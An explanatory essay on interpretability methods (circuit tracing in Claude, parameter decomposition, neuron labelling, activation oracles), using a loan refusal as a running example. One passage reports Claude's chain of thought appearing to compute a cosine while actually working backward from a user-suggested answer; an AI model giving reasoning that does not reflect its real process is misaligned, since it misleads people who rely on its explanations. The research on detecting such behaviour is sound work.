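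It does not by itself distinguish a "both" rule from an "either" rule, though. Suppose an internal feature receives 0.5 from low income and 0.5 from short employment. The feature needs both inputs to become active if its threshold is 0.8, but only one if its threshold is 0.3. The links have the same strength in each case, so a researcher has to look up the threshold or remove one input and see whether the feature stays active.

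### How Claude added 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum. Internal features for numbers close in size to the inputs activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. Another pathway handles only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Near the output, the pathways combine to favour 95.

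Lindsey and colleagues compare the middle step to a lookup table, since the model seems to have memorised what each pair of last digits adds up to. Ameisen and colleagues explain why it needs such a step. An internal feature adds up what it receives from the two numbers, say g from the first and h from the second, and becomes active if the total is high enough. Take that level as zero, and suppose one internal feature were active for every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. We know that

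[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive. The internal feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. So no internal feature can detect a sum directly from the two numbers.

The graph describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested the graph against Claude itself. They took one group of internal features at a time, reversed the sign of its activations and observed the effect on later features and on the answer. Reversing the group for "ends in 6" suppressed the last-digit pathway, left the size estimate mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the group for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such patterns.

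The answer 98 does not show that the model skipped the carry, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The size estimate hardly changed, which I find more telling. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry, so disrupting the ones should affect the tens as well. Even so, the claim that Claude did not carry the 1 rests on the absence of that step from an incomplete graph. In another case, where Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of a calculation, they noted that the model might be calculating in a way their method could not detect.

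The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation, and found the same pathways. They think the model's explanation doesn't match these pathways because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. That would explain why the model described how people add.

### Naming an internal feature

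A researcher adds labels such as "ends in 6" to the raw graph, choosing them mainly by reading the texts that most activate each internal feature and checking which output tokens the feature promotes. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues could also run the model on all 10,000 problems from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot which ones activated each feature.

The plots revealed several mistakes in the labels. From the example texts alone, the researchers had thought the feature for 6 + 9 stood for any sum ending in 5. They had also confused rough estimates at different scales. Nobody can draw a complete plot for a concept like "financial hardship", and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much worse in less tidy areas than arithmetic.

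The corrected label proved useful outside arithmetic. The same feature, for 6 + 9, is active in citations of scientific journals, for example when the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

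A label that fits a neuron's behavior in one set of texts does not always fit in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in an older language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, it was most active on sentences about dated events, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, it was most active on descriptions of people taking things like a document or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

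To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held top sentences or randomly drawn ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for directions the researchers picked at random. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

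Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens largely because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space. So the sentences furthest in any given direction are likely to be close together, and therefore alike. A person who reads ten of them will see a real resemblance, but may learn little from it about what the neuron does elsewhere.

This experiment is five years old and did not use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to make each internal feature active only rarely, but newer tests have found related problems with them. The standard check, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), is to give a language model a feature's label and see whether it can predict where the feature will be active in new text. A good score may depend on how much the new text resembles the old.

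Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on Serbian, which can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, with fixed rules for converting between them. Internal features labelled by meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English, and they missed it more in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Nothing in the labels indicated where they would fail. A lender relying on an internal feature it had labelled "missed payment" from English examples might overlook a missed payment in an application written in Serbian. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, had already found that internal features for whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently between datasets.

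A label can also be too broad or have exceptions that nobody has noticed. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 internal features that people had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 of the features. *DECODE* (2026) discusses features that seem to track a concept but stay inactive in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature is active instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Tests that examine one feature at a time will miss these exceptions, because each feature looks coherent by itself.

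An accurately labelled internal feature may matter little to the model's answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. A sparse autoencoder produced features that responded very strongly to particular names. With fifteen of these features removed together, the model still completed 98% of the test sentences correctly. When Munigety changed the wording or the names, the features often responded as before but had much less effect on the output. This is one independent researcher's work on one simple task, so it doesn't show how often the same thing happens in current models.

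### Grouping, pruning and telling the story

A concept rarely corresponds to one internal feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all twelve. Researchers therefore group related features into a "supernode" and give it one name.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a circuit for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". Their diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the group of features for Texas with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *ADAG* (2026) reports that another team found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Claude or to one group of researchers.

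How features are grouped depends on what the researcher wants to show. For example, three internal features may respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. They belong together in a graph about acronyms because the word begins with D, but a researcher might reasonably separate them in a graph about electronics. To avoid fitting the groups to the results, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. This is a useful safeguard, but a different grouping might have passed the same tests. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they usually tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

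Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping, which can take a person one or two hours per graph. To test each group, they gave another language model a description of it and asked which one of ten internal features belonged to it. This model chose correctly 67% of the time for groups made by people and 81–83% of the time for groups of similar size made by the first model. The first model also found the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, but its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known pathways.

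These scores measure whether a group is easy to recognise from its description, not whether its members have the same function in the circuit. The method ignores the links between internal features. It also still relies on human judgement, because Patel and colleagues tell the language model what makes a group useful. In the Dallas graph, for instance, they allow several Southern states to share a group as long as Texas has its own.

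Someone must also choose how much of the graph to prune. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so a program removes the nodes and links that contribute least to the output. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, a threshold that Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary. In one of their examples, this threshold left 55 nodes, while 95% would have left 236 and 70% would have left 27.

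The type of transcoder also affects how many steps the account has. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven links between internal features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduces the chain to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is much easier to read, but it can hide steps the model takes.

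Finally, someone has to turn the graph into an account that a reader can follow. Lindsey and colleagues leave out parts they consider boring, such as the many features that only register that a prompt is about numbers. They describe the published diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and they did not measure how much of the answer each diagram explains. Miller found that everyday explanations are selective in the same way. Being selective makes the account easier to accept, but it does not make it more faithful.

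They also chose the circuits they published from the prompts where the method gave them satisfying insight, which they estimated at about a quarter of those they tried. So a lender that traced a refusal this way could not count on an intelligible answer. The estimate dates from March 2025 and concerns one model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the work, as Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe.

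Some of the failures happen because the method copies the attention weights, so it can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. When Claude is asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers B. The graph traces the answer to internal features that are active on the right option, but doesn't show how the model recognised that option as right. In the loan case, a graph might show that information about the applicant's debts reached the word "Decision:" without explaining why the model attended to her debts and not to her savings. Errors can obstruct tracing just as much. For one disguised request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from.

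### A cause that needs a separate justification

Where circuit tracing works, it can reveal influences on an answer that the model's own explanation often omits. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that someone had got 4. In its chain of thought, Claude appeared to calculate the cosine as 0.8, but the graph showed that it had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get that value. Changing the suggested answer changed the chain of thought to match. A circuit could similarly reveal that a refusal depended on an employee's note that the model's explanation never mentioned, but it wouldn't show why the model attended to the note.

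The interventions also provide information about what would have changed the answer, but the applicant can't use it because she cannot reverse the sign of an internal feature. To give her advice she can act on, the lender still has to run the model on an altered application.

Judging whether the model decided correctly requires knowledge from outside the circuit. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude read about a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and proposed asking her about visual disturbances. The graph led from her symptoms to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and from there to the question. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of pre-eclampsia, it proposed asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit its second diagnosis.

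*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes this as evidence that the model used a process resembling understanding rather than a superficial association. That seems a fair reading of the graph, though the graph is only approximate. But a doctor would approve of the question because of what medicine has established about pre-eclampsia. If the model had learned a false connection between a symptom and a disease, the graph could show an equally orderly path from one to the other.

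Even for addition, someone has to work out separately whether the method is reliable. If we read the last step as choosing the number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate, then an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 89 would lead to 85, which is wrong. The method is therefore reliable only if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum. This argument comes from arithmetic, and no node in the graph represents it. Finding out whether Claude's estimates are accurate enough requires comparing its answers with the correct sums.

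## Do explanations in terms of parameters remove the need for an interpreter?

When Anthropic's researchers traced circuits in Claude, they replaced the feed-forward blocks with transcoders and copied the attention weights without explaining them. The circuits they found are therefore partly those of a substitute model. Since a network computes with its parameters, an explanation in terms of parameters might not need a substitute.

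Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, make this argument in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). A transcoder has a different design from the block it replaces and is usually much wider, so it can compute things in ways the original could not. Its designer also has to guess beforehand what form the computation takes. If researchers instead split the network's parameters into pieces, any selection of pieces is still a set of parameters that the original network could run with. The same procedure works for both attention and feed-forward blocks. Bushnaq and colleagues hope it will eventually let people edit a model predictably and foresee its behavior on unfamiliar texts.

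### One matrix, many sums

A matrix of parameters turns one vector into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, measures how much of one direction the incoming vector contains and outputs a proportional amount of another direction. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways, and the matrix itself doesn't determine which to use.

Take a vector of two numbers, debt and income, and a matrix that passes both on unchanged. Here are two ways to split it, with a semicolon between rows:

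[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]

[1 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½]

The first split runs along the axes. One piece copies the debt and the other copies the income, so an applicant with a debt of 3 and an income of 1 gives (3, 0) and (0, 1). The second split runs along the diagonals. One piece responds to debt plus income and the other to debt minus income. For the same applicant, they give (2, 2) and (1, −1), which also add up to (3, 1).

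A researcher who found the first pair of directions might report that the network represents debt and income separately. If she found the second pair, she might report that it represents the scale of the applicant's finances and the gap between debt and income. Both reports fit the matrix exactly, and any other two directions at right angles would also split it exactly.

One way to choose is to prefer the split that needs the fewest pieces for each applicant. If every application listed a debt or an income but never both, each would need one axis piece or two diagonal pieces, so researchers would choose the axes. If every applicant's debt equalled their income, one diagonal piece would be enough, so they would choose the diagonals. If debts and incomes varied widely, either split would need both its pieces for almost every applicant, and neither would be preferable. So what researchers find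 in the parameters depends partly on the inputs they run.

### Pieces that survive removal

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one piece that reads along v and writes along u. Δ is the remainder that the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so that they can handle concepts in superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues could also group the pieces into larger parameter components but rarely did, because they could usually interpret single pieces.

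A second neural network uses the model's activations to assign each piece an importance value g, between 0 and 1, at every token position. A value of 0 means that weakening or removing the piece there is predicted to leave the model's output unchanged, and a value of 1 means that doing so is predicted to change it. Training penalises high values so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

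The training program then tests these predictions. It multiplies each piece by a number between the piece's importance, g, and 1, runs the model with the altered parameters and measures how much the output changes. A piece with importance 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with importance 0 can end up at any strength from 0 to 1. There are too many combinations to try, so the program draws some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible, which is the "adversarial" part.

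Removing all the unimportant pieces at once is an easier test, but it can mislead. Two pieces may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one changes a lot. A fake decomposition could also pass the easier test perfectly without containing anything about how the model works. It would have one invented piece for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text and has zero importance on every other. This decomposition fails the harder test because the pieces for other texts interfere when the program turns some of them back on.

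Training also penalizes pieces that matter often, which makes it more likely to split up a piece that does unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to make pieces simple, and they say nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a piece is.

### How much of the model the pieces capture

In a test on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. It left out the table that turns tokens into vectors and the matrix that produces the final word scores. Just under 10,000 of the pieces were in use, and an average token position needed 205 of them.

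The table gives the model's loss with various pieces removed. The loss is the average of −log(probability of the correct next token), so lower is better. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
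| Random partial removals | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Going from 2.71 to 2.94 means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a fifth. The original model was already this good after about 12% of its training, so the short account misses much of what it learned later. The result is still good by the standards of the field. The only other published figure that Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though the models are too different for a strict comparison.

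Adversarial removals do much more damage. KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point little of the original predictions can have remained. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are essential.

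Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but not complete robustness. A determined search can find sets of idle pieces whose tiny, accidental effects add up, so that removing them together changes the output, and a rule against this could exclude good explanations. The researchers suggest requiring robustness to the removals people are realistically going to make, but admit they have no satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. This is sensible, but it makes a piece's importance depend partly on what somebody plans to do with the model.

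There is some evidence that the pieces are not just products of the settings. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of internal features in use rose almost in proportion to the space available.

The method may not work as well on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. A language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one text from another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing, compared with 62% for pieces from Cao and colleagues' own method. This result covers only one matrix and comes from researchers with a competing method. Bushnaq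 and colleagues had found that, in their original four-layer model, the method scored about as well as ordinary transcoders on a similar test, once they filtered out very low importance values.

Cao and colleagues argue that a matrix can be split into pieces in many ways and that the parameters alone don't identify which split the model uses. Their method therefore ties each piece to a feature in the activations. That may well help, but if people misunderstand a feature, they will also misunderstand the piece tied to it. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition under their definition, so the two approaches may differ less than the argument for parameters implies.

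### Who says what a piece does

No step in the decomposition produces a description in words. In the study by Bushnaq and colleagues, an automatic procedure wrote the first labels, and the researchers found several omissions in them. For instance, the labels didn't mention that two pieces respond mainly to tokens just after the first token of a text.

Even the question "When is this piece active?" sometimes has two answers, one based on when the piece responds strongly and one based on when it has high importance. One piece in an attention block responds strongly to "is", "was", "seems" and "remains", which the label "linking verbs" would describe. But its importance is usually high only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", and not when it follows "he" or "they". Bushnaq and colleagues explained this by finding two other pieces it works with, one for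 "it" and one mainly for "there".

This is progress on attention, which circuit tracing could not explain. The score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is an exact sum, with one term for each pair of pieces from the two matrices. The researchers could therefore see which pair made the verb attend to "it". They named the result using grammatical terms, "existential" and "expletive" constructions, but the model doesn't quite follow the grammar. A verb late in a text sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

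The researchers also traced two circuits through the whole model. Given "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They removed as many pieces as they could while keeping this prediction fairly robust to adversarial removals, and 150 pieces remained. The two strongest routes are simple to describe. One carries information that the subject is female from "princess" to the position of "lost", and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun. Removing the last piece of the first route from the model changes the top prediction to "his".

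Without the adversarial test, pruning left only six pieces, which make up almost exactly these two routes. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. But under adversarial removals the probability fell below 0.0005, because nothing in the six pieces suppresses the routes to other words. The six-piece explanation is therefore badly incomplete, though most people would prefer it because it is short and names two sensible causes. Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation of the larger graph covers nearly the same pieces, and they say they didn't try to understand the rest.

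Their label for the first route also needs care. One piece of that route is active on female names and passages about women, but also in some scientific texts. "Female" describes what the researchers think the piece contributes to this sentence.

The second circuit closes a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning left 158 pieces in the circuit. Removing two late pieces from the full model cut the probability of ">" to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing marks, such as ")". This is good evidence that the two pieces help to select the angled bracket in particular. The researchers couldn't find a good description of another piece in the same graph. It stays active over short passages that seem to lead up to some closing mark, but they couldn't work out which one.

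They also used the labels to edit the model by hand. Several pieces are active only at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They made one of these pieces write the direction for the letter "o" instead, so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, which shows that someone who understands a piece can predict the effect of changing it. However, the researchers had picked an unusually easy case, and ordinary training on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

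The graphs also don't give a full explanation. Their links record how strongly one piece influenced another on a particular text, but nobody could calculate the output from the links alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet described how the effects of different pieces combine. The "both" rule for loans differs from the "either" rule in how these effects combine.

### Two algorithms for one network

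Suppose somebody did work out every combination. There could still be more than one good description of what the network does. Imagine a tiny network that flags a joint loan application when exactly one of the two applicants has signed. Let a and b be 1 for a signature and 0 for none. The network computes

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = h₁ − 2h₂

and a program flags the application if the output is above ½.

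| Signatures | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One description is that the network flags applications that only one of the two people signed, with h₁ showing whether anybody signed and h₂ showing whether both did. Another is that the network adds two binary digits. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so h₂ is the digit to carry and the output is the digit that remains.

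We might try to decide between the two descriptions by intervening. If we take an application with both signatures and replace its h₂ with the 0 from an application with one signature, the output becomes 2 and the program flags it. Both descriptions predict this, the first because somebody has signed and the check for both is now off, and the second because the sum is 2 and the network has carried nothing. They agree for every swap of this kind. They would disagree if there were a third applicant and two of the three had signed, since the first suggests a flag and the second does not. But the network has no third input, so we can't test that case.

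Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem systematically, using logical functions and networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms fitted one network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of its activations. They consider whether this matters, since for some purposes an explanation may only need to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it. Either description of the signature network would do for those purposes, but an applicant who asks which rule the lender applied expects a single answer.

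An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that changing the activations has the effect the algorithm predicts. Researchers usually test this by swapping activations. They usually allow only linear mappings, in which a variable corresponds to one or more directions in the activations, but the definition doesn't require this.

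In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any function, any network can match any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. In an experiment, their mappings scored perfectly even on language models with random parameters, which couldn't do the task. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

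The test is therefore informative only if somebody restricts the mapping, and that restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Parameter decomposition also depends on assumptions, which are reasonable but don't come from the parameters themselves. It looks for rank-one pieces, prefers few of them, and counts a piece as simpler if it matters less often.

### Knowing how it works and what it is for

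In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. One of his examples is a cash register, which adds prices using digits and rules for carrying, and could run on gears or electronics. He explained why it should add rather than multiply by looking at shopping. For instance, buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order of the goods shouldn't affect the bill.

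Parameter decomposition starts close to the level of implementation, with a network's parameters in place of gears. Researchers then try to work upwards to an algorithm, but the signature network shows that this may lead to more than one algorithm. The reasons why the task is appropriate are not in the machine, as with the lender's postcode list.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested how much complete access to a machine helps someone understand it. They simulated the 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They knew all the connections and could record every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied methods neuroscientists use to study brains.

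When Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a chip, some removals stopped just one of the games. Each of those transistors takes part in some basic operation that the other games happened not to need in the same way, but a researcher who knew nothing about chips might conclude that she had found a transistor specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording could recognise this as a mistake because engineers had designed the chip and understood it. Nobody has such a design for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues search through combinations of removals, which is a much harder test than removing one part at a time. It can show that the model needs a piece to produce "her", but not whether "female" is the right name for what that piece does.

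### Making the parts easier to read

One optimistic reply is to train models differently. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced nearly all the parameters to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This addresses part of the problem that different parameters can produce the same output. The rotations that leave an ordinary network's output unchanged would usually turn many of these zeros into other numbers, so most of the alternatives would not be sparse enough. This gives us a good reason to study individual neurons rather than mixtures of them.

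One of their circuits closes a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. The attention block uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit still did the task when the researchers switched off the rest of the model, and the model failed without the circuit. This is about as clear as any circuit found so far. But the first test switches off everything else at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their six-piece problem affects many circuits found this way.

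Gao and colleagues found that, at a given size, sparser models were easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but it was hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. The researchers had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary networks might not need such treatment. He wrote that most neurons track one main concept, and that researchers missed this because they had poor tools and gave up on explanations too early. Cammarata also works at Goodfire, where Bushnaq and colleagues had started from the premise that neurons don't always correspond to single, readable computations.

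His best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote with Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, helped make such neurons well known, and many researchers took them as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. When he looked at the same pictures again, he saw that they shared a V shape. This description makes predictions about what else the neuron responds to. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

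For language models, his evidence comes from audits he calls preliminary. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each side as a "pole". In Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. With newer AI tools, he now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

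In the blog post *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes the essay at length and considers the essay an important update, but warns against reading these figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two percentages come from different models, and the tools had also changed. The technical paper with the details had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the dispute in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

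The critics mostly object to what Cammarata counts as one concept. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought that Cammarata's definition was too loose and that several of his examples still had more than one meaning. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He calls this recursive generalisation. The neuron's history connects the three, but someone who knew only the first two would have trouble predicting the third.

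Some of his other cases are more convincing. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and a few pieces of Bengali. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too, though he could easily have found none. But people are very good at finding common themes, and Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators had found patterns in most of the sentence sets for directions chosen at random. Someone auditing a neuron for a single meaning needs to show how often the same effort finds one in random directions.

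*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Nanda's point that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, because each concept may have a clear direction that doesn't line up with any neuron. In the matrix example, someone who studied a network of diagonal pieces one number at a time would see debt and income mixed together, even though each piece had a simple meaning.

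### From readable parts to a readable reason

Even if Cammarata is right and somebody labels every neuron in the lender's model correctly, the labels might still be too coarse for the applicant. A neuron that detects missed payments could also have a minor function of detecting payment holidays, in which the bank agrees to let a borrower skip a month. An auditor would reasonably describe this as one main function and a related minor one. But if the applicant took a payment holiday, her whole complaint could be about the minor one.

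Nanda raises a more general problem about combinations. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, he says a neuron for pointed objects looks harmless, but together with one for socks it could be part of a plan to take over the world. In the loan case, suppose "missed payment" and "agreed with the bank" are both active. The second may cancel the effect of the first, or it may have no effect on the refusal. We can't tell which from the labels, because it depends on how later layers combine the two.

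Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to understand as people understand more of them, as with a crossword, because each one limits what its neighbours could mean. This may well help with combinations. This expectation also makes him doubt that researchers can simply look for a part responsible for deception, since he expects the word to cover many smaller mechanisms that people haven't yet identified. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which welcomes the essay while granting that it may be wrong, expresses the hope that engineers will one day switch off undesirable parts of a model, such as those for cheating or deceiving. If Cammarata is right about deception, somebody will first have to decide which of the smaller mechanisms count as deception.

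Explaining a refusal would require the same kind of decision. Even the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied uses 205 pieces per token position, so reading a 300-token application would involve about 61,500 uses of a piece. A program could probably discard the many uses that concern punctuation and grammar. But the rest would still include different answers for an applicant who compares herself with her brother and for one whom the model approved last year, so somebody who understood the question would have to choose between them.

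## Can another model put the internals into words?

A language model could read all 61,500 labels to find out why the lender's model refused one application, which no person could do. Language models already write most such labels. Researchers now also feed the activations directly to a second model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in ordinary sentences.

### Labels for single neurons

OpenAI made the first large attempt at machine-written labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 some texts with the neuron's activation at every token and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and some other texts, and asked it to predict the neuron's activation at each token. A description scored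 well if the predicted activations rose and fell with the real ones. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the great majority scored poorly.

A description can also score well without naming what the neuron responds to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the score cannot distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that usually accompanies it. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "arrears" and GPT-4 labels it "missed payments". The label will predict the neuron's activations well in bank letters, but not in an application where the borrower writes "I was late in March".

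Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran two harder tests on GPT-4's descriptions. In the first, they checked whether a neuron was active on all the texts that mentioned the concept in its description, and on no others. In the second, they changed the neuron's activation and checked whether the model's output changed as it should if the neuron carried that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest scores had many errors on the first test, and the second gave little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

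The applicant needs a description of many of the model's internal numbers on one text. A verbalizer provides this, whereas a neuron's label describes one number across many texts.

### Asking questions about activations

One kind of verbalizer is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and train a small set of extra parameters. The oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer, a program adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

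new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here |v| is the length of v. The formula gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle receives only the direction of v.

Training needs examples with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues used about a million of them. Some are questions about instructions the model had received, for instance to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from.

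An oracle could do well on such questions by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering like any other reader. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested it on information that the text did not contain. Some of their models had learned to play Taboo, in which they give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. Other models had learned invented biographies of 100 people. The oracle received only the activations for "My name is" and a name, and was asked about details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

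These oracles seem to pick up information that isn't in the text, but most of their answers on these tasks were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low. The person asking therefore needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

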